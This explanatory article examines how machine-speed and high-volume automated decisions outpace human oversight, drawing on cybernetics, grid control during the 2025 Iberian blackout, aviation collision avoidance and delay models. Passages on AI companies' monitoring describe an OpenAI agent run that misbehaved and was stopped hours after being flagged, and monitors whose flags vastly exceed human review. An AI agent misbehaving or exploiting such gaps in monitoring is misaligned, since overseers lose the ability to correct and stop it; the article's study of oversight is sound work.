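# Human oversight and machine-speed decisions in society

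## What does it mean for decisions to outpace human oversight?

Power grids, stock exchanges, payment systems and air defences make many decisions automatically because the decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to make individually. Human oversight is people's ability to see what such a system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time to affect the result. Decisions outpace oversight when people can review and respond to them only after the result is settled.

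Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that even if people could eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, they might take longer to understand it than the machine takes to run. Human criticism of a machine, though possible in theory, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was answering the then common assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they put into it everything that comes out. He cited as evidence programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics those people had not foreseen.

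Wiener's simplest illustration is a car whose driver can see and whose brakes work, but which may already have hit a wall by the time she reacts to what she sees. In another, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory example happens at inhuman speed. The owner could have switched the line off at any time in those six months, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared the situation with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. For practical purposes, this can be as bad as paralysis. Control therefore requires timely information as well as an off switch.

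Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same two losses in September 2026, when he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could move too fast for people to follow it or to intervene. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study of how AI companies delegate their own research to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little direction.

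### Latency and the timing of review

Decision latency is the time from an event to an effective response. It includes noticing the event, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. Deciding is not always the slow part. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three lags: from an agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The last lag was about nine tenths of the total, so an instant warning would have saved at most 15 minutes. This is only one incident, as described by the company itself, but it suggests that the speed of the warning can be a poor measure of oversight.

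People can review a decision at three points. In review before action, the process waits for a person to approve each decision. In review during action, the process runs while a person watches and can intervene. In review after action, a person examines decisions the system has already made. Engineers and lawyers often speak instead of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adds a human "out of the loop", who has no direct part in the system's operation, and a human "in command", who decides at a high level how the system works.

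Review before action delays every decision by the time the reviewer takes, which is tolerable for a mortgage but unworkable for an airbag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible by construction when an agent plans and acts across a long task. Review during action works only if the person can respond before the harm develops, and it needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Review after action needs a record of what the system did. It comes too late to stop the original decision, but it may allow a reversal or compensation, and it can improve the next decision.

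The timing of a person's review is separate from how much the person can change. Chiodo and colleagues describe the human in a system as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program consults. They count a consultation as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. A route planner that offers one route to accept or reject gives the driver what they call trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver makes a real choice at the end, and if it asks her about the journey at each stage, she helps to shape the plan. They use "trivial" in its mathematical sense and agree that a person who can only stop the machine may still have a crucial safety role.

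A signature is weak evidence of oversight. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Under the definition of control in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), people must be able to act while intervention can still change the outcome. For an irreversible decision, that means acting before the point of no return. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time and delayed notification among the failures of oversight, and class both as faults of process and workflow rather than of the human. This classification matters because, when something goes wrong, it is easy to blame the person who had four seconds to object.

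### Too fast and too many

Speed and volume need different remedies, but writers often treat them as one problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that act both too fast and at too large a scale for their overseers to keep up. Many systems do have both problems.

A single decision is too fast for people when they cannot respond soon enough to make a difference. Adding staff does not help, because a thousand people watching a car crash would fire the airbag no sooner than one person would. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) gives an example from computer security, where the firm CrowdStrike documented an intruder moving from one machine to another inside a network in 27 seconds. A person cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. CrowdStrike sells defences against such intrusions, and the figure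 may not be typical, but a person would still be too slow if the true time were several times longer.

Decisions are too many when they exceed review capacity, the number that people can properly examine in a given time, even if each decision is slow. Academic conferences don't need verdicts on papers within seconds, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites estimates that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. About one in twenty papers accepted at two other computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where capacity grows slowly and anyone can submit more material with little effort, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The figures fit that argument but don't prove it, since a reviewer with only one paper to read can also be careless.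 More reviewers or fewer submissions would help when volume is the problem.

The volume of AI activity that needs checking can far exceed what people review. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them, chosen by automated filtering and accompanied by AI-written summaries. At that pace, one week's flags would take 2,000 weeks to read, or about 38 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because people could perhaps read more than 50, and a good filter would remove mostly false alarms. It is unclear how good the filter is, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

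Too many warnings can also make people respond too late, because each warning waits in a queue until someone reads it. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags while people continue to read 50 a week, which would leave the last flag waiting nearly two years. They acknowledge that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt that it could do so enough.

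### The cybernetic gap and the ethical gap

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) starts from the observation that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. A process becomes faster when more of it happens relative to something else, or when it comes before an event it used to follow. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shock wave reaches them. The waves travel at the same speed as before, but detection, transmission and reaction together now take less time than the wave takes to arrive. The controller can also be the slower side, even where no computer is involved. An empire loses a province if the province can raise an army and dig in before troops arrive from the capital. Wiener had already noted that a difference in speed causes trouble whichever side is faster. An individual scientist, for example, works inside a process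 so slow that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life, and can see only a small part of it.

Sandberg names two gaps. The cybernetic gap is the difference in speed between a process and the means of controlling it. A faster controller, which may itself be a machine, can close it. The delay a controller can tolerate before it makes matters worse can be calculated mathematically. The ethical gap is the difference in speed between computation and the human world that should set its goals. A faster controller does not close this gap and may widen it, because the system then pursues the old goal more efficiently. In the bottle factory, sensors that halted a jammed line within a millisecond would not prevent the owner's bankruptcy. Sandberg makes a similar point about circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when a measured quantity passes a set limit. They stop the events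 that somebody described in advance but may let any others through, which can create a false sense of security.

The two gaps are harder to separate in practice than in theory. When people complain that technology outpaces ethics, Sandberg replies that part of the trouble is a shortage of information, and that nobody can decide rationally before there is something to decide on. Legislators who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the evidence. Many cybernetic gaps can be measured in seconds, but Sandberg offers no measure of the ethical gap, and it is hard to see what the unit would be.

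### Some timescales

The figures below range from thousandths of a second to more than a year. Some measure how long a person or machine takes, while the missile's flight time measures how long people have.

| Event | Time | What the time measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire | 15 to 30 milliseconds after the crash begins | Machine decision | Sandberg |
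| A chess grandmaster realises that her king is in checkmate | About 650 milliseconds | Human recognition, without any movement | Johnson and colleagues |
| A person notices a cue and physically reacts, at the quickest in many activities | About 1 second | Human recognition and action | Johnson and colleagues |
| A missile flies between Moscow and Washington | About 30 minutes | Time available for a decision | Sandberg |
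| OpenAI stops a misbehaving agent's run | Up to about 2 hours 50 minutes | Warning, review and remedy together | Pistillo and colleagues |
| The US Congress considers a bill on AI risk, S. 2938 | Over 13 months, and still a bill in November 2026 | Legislation, unfinished | Pistillo and colleagues |

The human reaction times come from Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a study of sudden price movements in stock markets. Even a chess grandmaster giving the board her full attention needs 20 to 40 times as long to recognise a familiar danger as the airbag unit needs to decide. At that point she has not yet begun to deliberate, which means weighing reasons with a chance to change one's mind. Deliberation is possible only at the longer times further down the table. Sandberg estimates that half an hour leaves time for a telephone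 call between two governments and little else.

The last row is a lower limit for a single bill, and many bills never pass. Even after a law passes, its requirements may not apply for years. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be overseen by people who can monitor them and detect anomalies. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU has moved the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Some of this slowness is useful. Sandberg writes that many human systems have layers that change at different speeds, with constitutions beneath laws, policies, social norms and fashions, which lets the slower layers observe and control the quicker ones. They lose that control when the layers become disconnected.

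An airbag that waited for approval would protect nobody, but it is an easy case because its purpose is the same in every crash and engineers can decide years ahead what it should do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a similar approach to computer security, in which an accountable person decides in advance what the machine may do at speed, the organisation can reverse the permitted actions in tolerable time, and people audit them afterwards. A drone pilot has a harder job. Sandberg observes that the pilot is the slowest part of a fast system and takes the blame both for its poor performance and for morally questionable actions, which only time to think could prevent. Automation allows responses that would be worthless if they came late, and more of them than people could make by hand. Waiting for people gives them a chance to discover that the evidence was misleading or the goal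 mistaken while they can still act on it, and it leaves somebody who can answer for the choice.

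## Why do large societies depend on automatic coordination?

Railways, power grids and air traffic all require many separate actions to be coordinated in time, and some of that coordination now happens without a human decision. Most of the arguments for why this happened predate modern computing. A sociologist, an economist, a cyberneticist and a scholar of organisations each pointed to a different shortage: control, local knowledge, possible responses and attention.

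### Four arguments

The sociologist James Beniger argued in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that industry became too fast for existing methods of managing it a century before the first computer. He defined control as purposive influence toward a predetermined goal. When goods moved by wagon or canal boat, merchants could manage them through letters and personal acquaintance. Steam power then made production and transport much faster, but information handling lagged behind, and Beniger called the result a crisis of control. In October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring 17. The company responded with strict timetables, written rules, regional managers and a chain of reporting. Beniger identified later crises in factories, distribution and consumer demand, and saw the telegraph, standard time, mass advertising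 and eventually the computer as responses to them.

The railway's remedy was to have people follow rules. Beniger's history explains why faster industry needs more control, but not why machines should exercise it. The need for control also does not guarantee that a solution will follow. In *Control through Communication* (1989), a history of record-keeping in American firms, JoAnne Yates found that new office technology often had little effect until managers adopted ideas that gave them a use for it.

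In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that if the economic problem is mainly one of adapting quickly to particular circumstances of time and place, the people familiar with those circumstances must make the final decisions. He noted that a central board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter for the decision. People on the spot know too little about conditions elsewhere, but prices make up for this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers far away use less of it without having to learn why.

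This coordination has no central decider, but people still make every decision in it. Hayek's argument supports spreading decisions out, which a society could do without machines. Sandberg adds another reason to spread them out, which is that the top of an organisation can respond too late, like the capital in his example of the rebellious province. Real organisations therefore tend to have faster subsystems lower down, including both local officials and relays.

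W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, gave the most general argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a controller trying to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are $V_D$ possible disturbances and the controller has $V_R$ responses, the number of outcomes $V_O$ that remain possible obeys

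$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

If a system faces nine possible disturbances and its controller has only three responses, at least three outcomes remain possible. The controller needs nine responses to hold the result to a single outcome. A small group of people with only a few responses therefore cannot stabilize a system that thousands of different events can disturb.

Ashby's law limits machines as strictly as it limits people, and it concerns the number of possible responses, regardless of their speed. Reducing the number of disturbances is another way to satisfy it. The railways Beniger describes did this when they replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones, so their clerks had less to reconcile.

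Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". His example was the US State Department, whose teletypes could not keep up with incoming messages during crises. The department planned to install faster printers, apparently without considering whether officials could read all the output. Simon concluded that a new information system reduces the demands on an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. This favours delegation and automated filtering, but a filter saves attention by keeping some information from people, so the way it selects that information is a concern.

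None of these four arguments comes with a deadline attached. In a power grid, physics sets one.

### How a power grid keeps its balance

The wires of an alternating-current grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply what customers use at every moment. When customers suddenly draw more than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the generators' heavy rotors, which slow down. The rotors of a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency, normally 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe, falls across the whole grid. Distant power stations can therefore respond to a shortage without knowing its cause, roughly as the users of tin in Hayek's example could respond to its price.

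The initial speed of the fall follows from a simple equation:

$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{S}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in power, $S$ is the combined rating of the running generators, and $H$ is the number of seconds the energy in the rotors could supply full output. If $H$ is 4 seconds and an isolated grid loses a tenth of its supply, frequency starts to fall at about 0.6 hertz per second. It would be down 1 hertz in 1.6 seconds if nothing responded.

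When a power grid's frequency falls, its turbines slow, and speed regulators called governors automatically open the turbines' valves to produce more power. European rules require this reserve power to be fully active within 30 seconds. The governors halt the fall in frequency, and a slower automatic control restores it to normal over the following minutes. Operators then arrange for other plants to take over so that the reserve is ready for the next event. If the fall is too steep for the governors and frequency reaches about 49 hertz, relays cut off customers in blocks, which engineers call load shedding. Other relays disconnect a line or a generator within a fraction of a second when current or voltage passes a set limit, to protect the equipment.

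People decide hours ahead which plants will run and how much reserve to hold, and they also choose the relay settings. The 1.6 seconds in the example is too short for them to choose which district to cut off, so they have to make that choice in advance.

Voltage is a separate problem with its own controls. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a professor of power engineering, explains voltage through reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that moves back and forth between equipment without doing lasting work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage, while heavily loaded lines and most customers' machines absorb it, which lowers voltage. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies by location, so a plant in the north can do little to correct it in the south.

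### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on a mild spring day because grid voltage rose too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever to result from overvoltage. Earlier grid failures typically began with extreme weather or overloaded lines and then spread through low voltage or frequency, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). The timeline below comes from the panel's report, with some details from *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Power Magazine's account of that report.

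| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08, and 12:19 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid. Operators reconnect lines and cut exports, which calms the swings but raises voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
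| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops, and the system collapses |

Spain's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe's 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. By then Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, counting smaller plants. That was roughly a tenth of the demand scheduled for 12:30, which an early report from the German university FAU (2025) put at 25 gigawatts. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so the missing power alone should not have brought the system down. But each plant that disconnected had also been absorbing reactive power,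 so its loss raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect.

Automatic protection spread the failure in some places and contained it in others. Relays at individual plants protected the plants' equipment but spread the failure. Some were set below the required limits, so their plants disconnected too early. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. By Bialek's account, it made matters worse because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power. In about a second and a half, frequency fell through all six levels at which the Spanish scheme cuts off customers, and the collapse continued. At the French border, protection opened the lines and kept the failure out of the rest of Europe. In *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the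 German technology outlet heise lists this separation among the things that worked.

Ashby's law describes the failure of load shedding well. The scheme could respond in only one way, to one measured quantity, and the disturbance was of a different kind. A faster scheme would not have helped. More inertia would not have been enough either, since Iberia still lost synchronism with Europe in the panel's simulations.

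The clearest case in the event of people being too slow for the task involved Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and could have lowered the voltage. Operators there switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some capacity minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling voltage down, and ENTSO-E found that they had no time to reconnect it. The panel now recommends automatic switching, which already existed at the time.

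In the hours before the blackout, though, operators had time to act. Voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but the Spanish grid operator judged that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Spanish rules also kept wind and solar plants at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so they did not respond to voltage. Conventional plants that supplied too little voltage control faced no financial penalty. Prices had coordinated the sale of energy well enough, but they could not coordinate voltage control because nobody paid for it or lost money by failing to provide it.

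The parties disagree about how much each of these failings mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its reactors worked correctly and mainly blames power plants that did not provide the control they were required to. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, places more blame on how the grid was run. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own such plants, paid for that review. ENTSO-E's panel found fault on both sides and no single root cause. This seems the safest reading, since companies with a stake in the dispute paid for the other two reports.

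EPRI does add a detail that bears on Simon's argument. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly on reactors and lines. Control-room software typically recalculates the state of a grid every five or ten minutes, so operators can take several actions before it shows the effects. Working quickly by hand may therefore have left them with a poorer picture of the system they were trying to stabilize.

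The blackout ranks at the highest level of Europe's scale for grid incidents, but the voltage rise that caused it did not count as a voltage violation on the same scale. A violation requires voltage to stay too high for more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints a passage of the panel's report showing that Spanish voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds.

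Bialek is wary of concluding that the grid simply needs more automation. He traces the first midday swing to faulty controls at a solar plant, and notes that software is replacing physical behaviour that never fails. Switching reactors automatically would still have been better than switching them manually that day, but it would also add another controller whose interactions with the others someone has to test.

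### When pilots get two instructions

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by planning minutes ahead. They work from a radar picture that refreshes every few seconds, and they speak over a radio channel that carries one voice at a time. This process is too slow when two aircraft are within about half a minute of colliding. Airliners therefore carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The units aboard the two aircraft exchange signals to coordinate their advice, then advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

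On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 approached each other at the same height above Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. According to the 2004 report of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision avoidance system on board both aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board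 died.

The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The BFU criticised him and the Russian crew, but also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in similar circumstances 17 months earlier. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, amended its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the crew reports the conflict is over.

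The rule settles in advance whether TCAS or the controller has authority, because the two have different information. TCAS measures the distance between the aircraft about once a second and coordinates both crews, while the controller works from older data and reaches the crews one at a time. Either could be wrong, but advice that depends on both crews acting together fails if one of them stops to weigh it against something else.

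The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that automatic control is not always preferable to human control. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots pulled it back up, until they lost control and the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

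Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and respond within about four seconds, although it had left the system out of their manuals. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had reason to doubt that pilots could intervene as quickly as its safety case required.

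Boeing added MCAS because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in certain steep manoeuvres, not because pilots reacted too slowly. MCAS made the aircraft behave more like the older 737, which helped airlines avoid costly retraining. There is a strong case for giving TCAS authority because no person could do its job in time. That case didn't apply to MCAS, yet Boeing let it act repeatedly against the crew on the evidence of one faulty sensor. The revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it.

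### Sheer volume

People could make some automatic decisions themselves if there were fewer of them. Since September 2023 the European Union has required large online platforms to file a record in a public database each time they remove or restrict something a user has posted. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), counted 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. The platforms report these decisions themselves, but the database is official.

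That is about 3.5 million decisions a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each and works six productive hours can make 360, so roughly 10,000 people would have to be on duty every day. That is a large workforce, but a possible one for eight of the world's richest companies. Finding the posts in the first place is harder. YouTube has for years said that users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. If each person watched for six hours a day, watching all of it once would take about 120,000 people a day for this platform alone, with no time to discuss difficult cases.

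Content moderation depends on automation partly because human reviewers cost money. Platforms could employ more reviewers, accept less material or leave more of it unchecked, and societies can debate how much human judgement they want. Balancing an electricity grid is different, because no amount of money would let a person do it by hand within a second.

### Needed speed and competitive speed

One way to tell these kinds of dependence apart is to imagine everyone slowing down by the same amount. If every governor and relay in Europe responded ten seconds later, parts of the grid would fail, because the rotors would still lose speed just as quickly. If TCAS advice came half a minute later, some aircraft would collide. Physical processes set the deadline in these cases, so agreeing to slow down would not change it. Where firms want only to be quicker than each other, as in some kinds of share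 trading, an equal delay could leave their order unchanged and do little harm to the rest of society.

Sandberg describes how rivalry can push speed past the point where it is useful. Ordinarily, each competitor stops buying speed when a further gain costs more than it earns. But if most of the reward goes to whoever is fastest, a competitor can rationally go beyond that point for a while to drive out slower rivals. Firms may also overspend because they misjudge how fast they need to be. Old systems, and those who cannot afford new ones, fall further behind, and being first can matter more than quality. The House committee found that pressure to catch up with Airbus's A320neo similarly shaped Boeing's schedule and cost decisions for the 737 MAX. Although that race was over months of development, it still resulted in an automatic function with too little checking.

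Many deadlines are created by people but are as hard to avoid as those set by physics. A company defending its network against automated attacks, for example, must respond quickly because its attackers act quickly and will not agree to slow down.

Physical deadlines also depend partly on earlier choices. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, above the harmonised European limit of 420. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, which left almost no margin between permitted operation and mass disconnection. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. These reserves cost money and stand idle most of the time, but they allow more time to respond. A society that runs its systems with little spare margin depends more on fast automation than it physically needs to.

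### Going back to manual working

Some automatic systems have no manual version to return to. Steam engines had mechanical governors before public electricity supply existed, and no large interconnected grid has ever relied on people to balance it second by second. If a grid's automatic controls fail, the realistic fallback is to shut it down and start again.

Restarting a grid is slow, skilled work that engineers seldom get to practise for real. After the Iberian collapse, crews had to start certain plants without outside power, build small islands of supply around them and then join the islands. Attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and several other areas, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Power Magazine reports that some equipment would not start, telephone systems stopped working, and solar plants that nobody could control destabilised the islands. Portugal's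 grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years. EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for grid operators to train on simulators or hold a certificate.

In December 2015, attackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the switches by hand. The companies then worked without much of their automation for some time. This was possible because the switches still had manual controls and the staff still knew how to use them. Restoring power would have taken longer at a distributor that had cut the manual controls or the trained staff to save money.

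Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and all the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, so the results are weak evidence about pilots who did not.

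Replacing lost staff may be harder than restoring faded skills, since a platform that dismissed its reviewers would need months to recruit and train thousands of new ones. Keeping a fallback means paying for people and equipment that may never be needed, which is hard to justify to a budget committee in a year without failures. In 2019 the US Congress nevertheless ordered a pilot programme, partly in response to the events in Ukraine, to test whether analogue and manual controls could protect the most important parts of the American grid.

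## How much delay can human control tolerate?

A crew that can close a switch by hand is a useful fallback only if it reaches the switch in time. Three simple models help estimate how much time people have. Control theory gives the longest delay at which corrections still work, queueing theory gives the time a case waits for a reviewer, and the economics of irreversible choices shows how much is worth giving up for more time to think. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless the text cites a source.

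### Correcting on old information

Suppose a quantity should stay at a target, and $x$ is its distance from that target. A controller, which may be a person or an office, learns of $x$ after a delay $d$ and pushes it back in proportion to what it saw:

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-d)$$

Here $x'(t)$ is the rate at which the deviation changes and $k$ is the strength of the correction. If $k$ is 0.05 per minute, the controller removes 5% of the observed deviation each minute. The delay covers all of decision latency, from noticing to acting.

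If the controller responds without delay, the deviation dies away smoothly however strong the correction is. A delayed controller can keep pushing after the deviation has gone, overshoot, and then have to correct its own error. The product $kd$ determines how bad this gets. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives two thresholds, with time rescaled so that $k$ equals 1. If $kd$ is at most $1/e$ (about 0.37), the deviation shrinks to nothing without overshooting. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), it swings from one side of the target to the other, by less each time. Above $\pi/2$, the swings grow, and doing nothing would be better because an uncorrected deviation in this model stays the same size.

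Both thresholds come from trying a solution of the form $e^{\lambda t}$, which gives $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda d}$. A smooth return requires a real $\lambda$. Substituting $y = -\lambda d$ gives $kd = y e^{-y}$, which never exceeds $1/e$ for real $y$, so a smooth return is possible only if $kd \le 1/e$. On the border between shrinking and growing waves, $\lambda$ is purely imaginary. Setting $\lambda = i\omega$ gives $\cos \omega d = 0$ and $\omega = k \sin \omega d$, so $kd = \pi/2$.

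With a delay of 10 minutes, a controller can remove at most 3.7% of the observed deviation per minute without overshooting. At 15.7% per minute, the deviation swings back and forth every 40 minutes and never settles. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) shows that stronger corrections become unstable at shorter delays. People who learn of a problem late therefore have to respond gently, which is hard to do in an emergency.

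Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for the change when a controller becomes fast enough to make a system stable. His example of a controller that is too slow is a person steering a boat, whose late reactions make it sway from side to side. He adds that a control system can suddenly become worse than useless when it can no longer track what it controls. This can happen suddenly because, in the model, a small rise in $kd$ past 1.57 turns shrinking waves into growing ones.

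The effect of a varying delay depends on how it varies. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a correction is stable with one fixed delay, it stays stable when the response is spread over many delays with the same average, as when a hundred officials each react to a problem with their own lag. A delay that changes over time can be more dangerous than a constant one with the same average. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) includes a case that resembles a committee that checks the figures once per period and keeps its correction constant until the next meeting. Its information is half a period old on average, and the correction is stable only if $k$ times the period is below 2. With a constant delay of half a period, the limit would be 3.14. A committee that meets every four weeks must therefore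 act more cautiously than an office whose figures are always two weeks old.

### Disturbances that grow on their own

Fires, bank runs and epidemics get worse when nobody acts. Adding a growth rate $a$ to the model gives

$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

The correction $k$ must exceed $a$, or the growth wins, but a correction that is too strong again causes growing waves. On the border, $a = k \cos \omega d$ and $\omega = k \sin \omega d$, which together give

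$$ad = \frac{\omega d}{\tan \omega d}$$

The right-hand side is below 1 for every $\omega d$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. If $ad$ is 1 or more, no choice of $k$ works.

A disturbance that doubles every $T$ minutes has a growth rate of $0.693/T$, so the longest tolerable delay is $1.44T$. If it doubles every 10 minutes, people have at most about 14.4 minutes to respond. By then the disturbance has grown to 2.7 times its original size.

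The practical limit is much lower than this theoretical limit, near which the controller has almost no room for error. With a delay of 7.2 minutes, any correction between $a$ and about $2.5a$ will stabilise the process. At 13 minutes the range narrows to between $a$ and $1.17a$, so a controller may fail if its measures are a fifth stronger or weaker than expected.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, estimated how much delay governments could tolerate in practice when trying to hold infections at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions. He fitted a model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. Shortly before full lockdown, infections doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days, while test reports lagged 9 to 12 days behind. For control to work despite uncertainty about how effective the restrictions were, the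 total delay had to be less than about 22.5% of the doubling time, or roughly one day. By the same rule, the limit for a disturbance that doubles every 10 minutes would be 2.25 minutes instead of 14.4.

Casella concluded that governments could fine-tune restrictions reliably only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would have raised that limit only to 1.2. Lockdowns could work despite the delay because a measure strong enough to make infections shrink needs no fine adjustment. But because of the delay, active reported cases in his model kept rising after lockdown began. In Italy they peaked at eight times their level at the start of lockdown, and in France at ten times.

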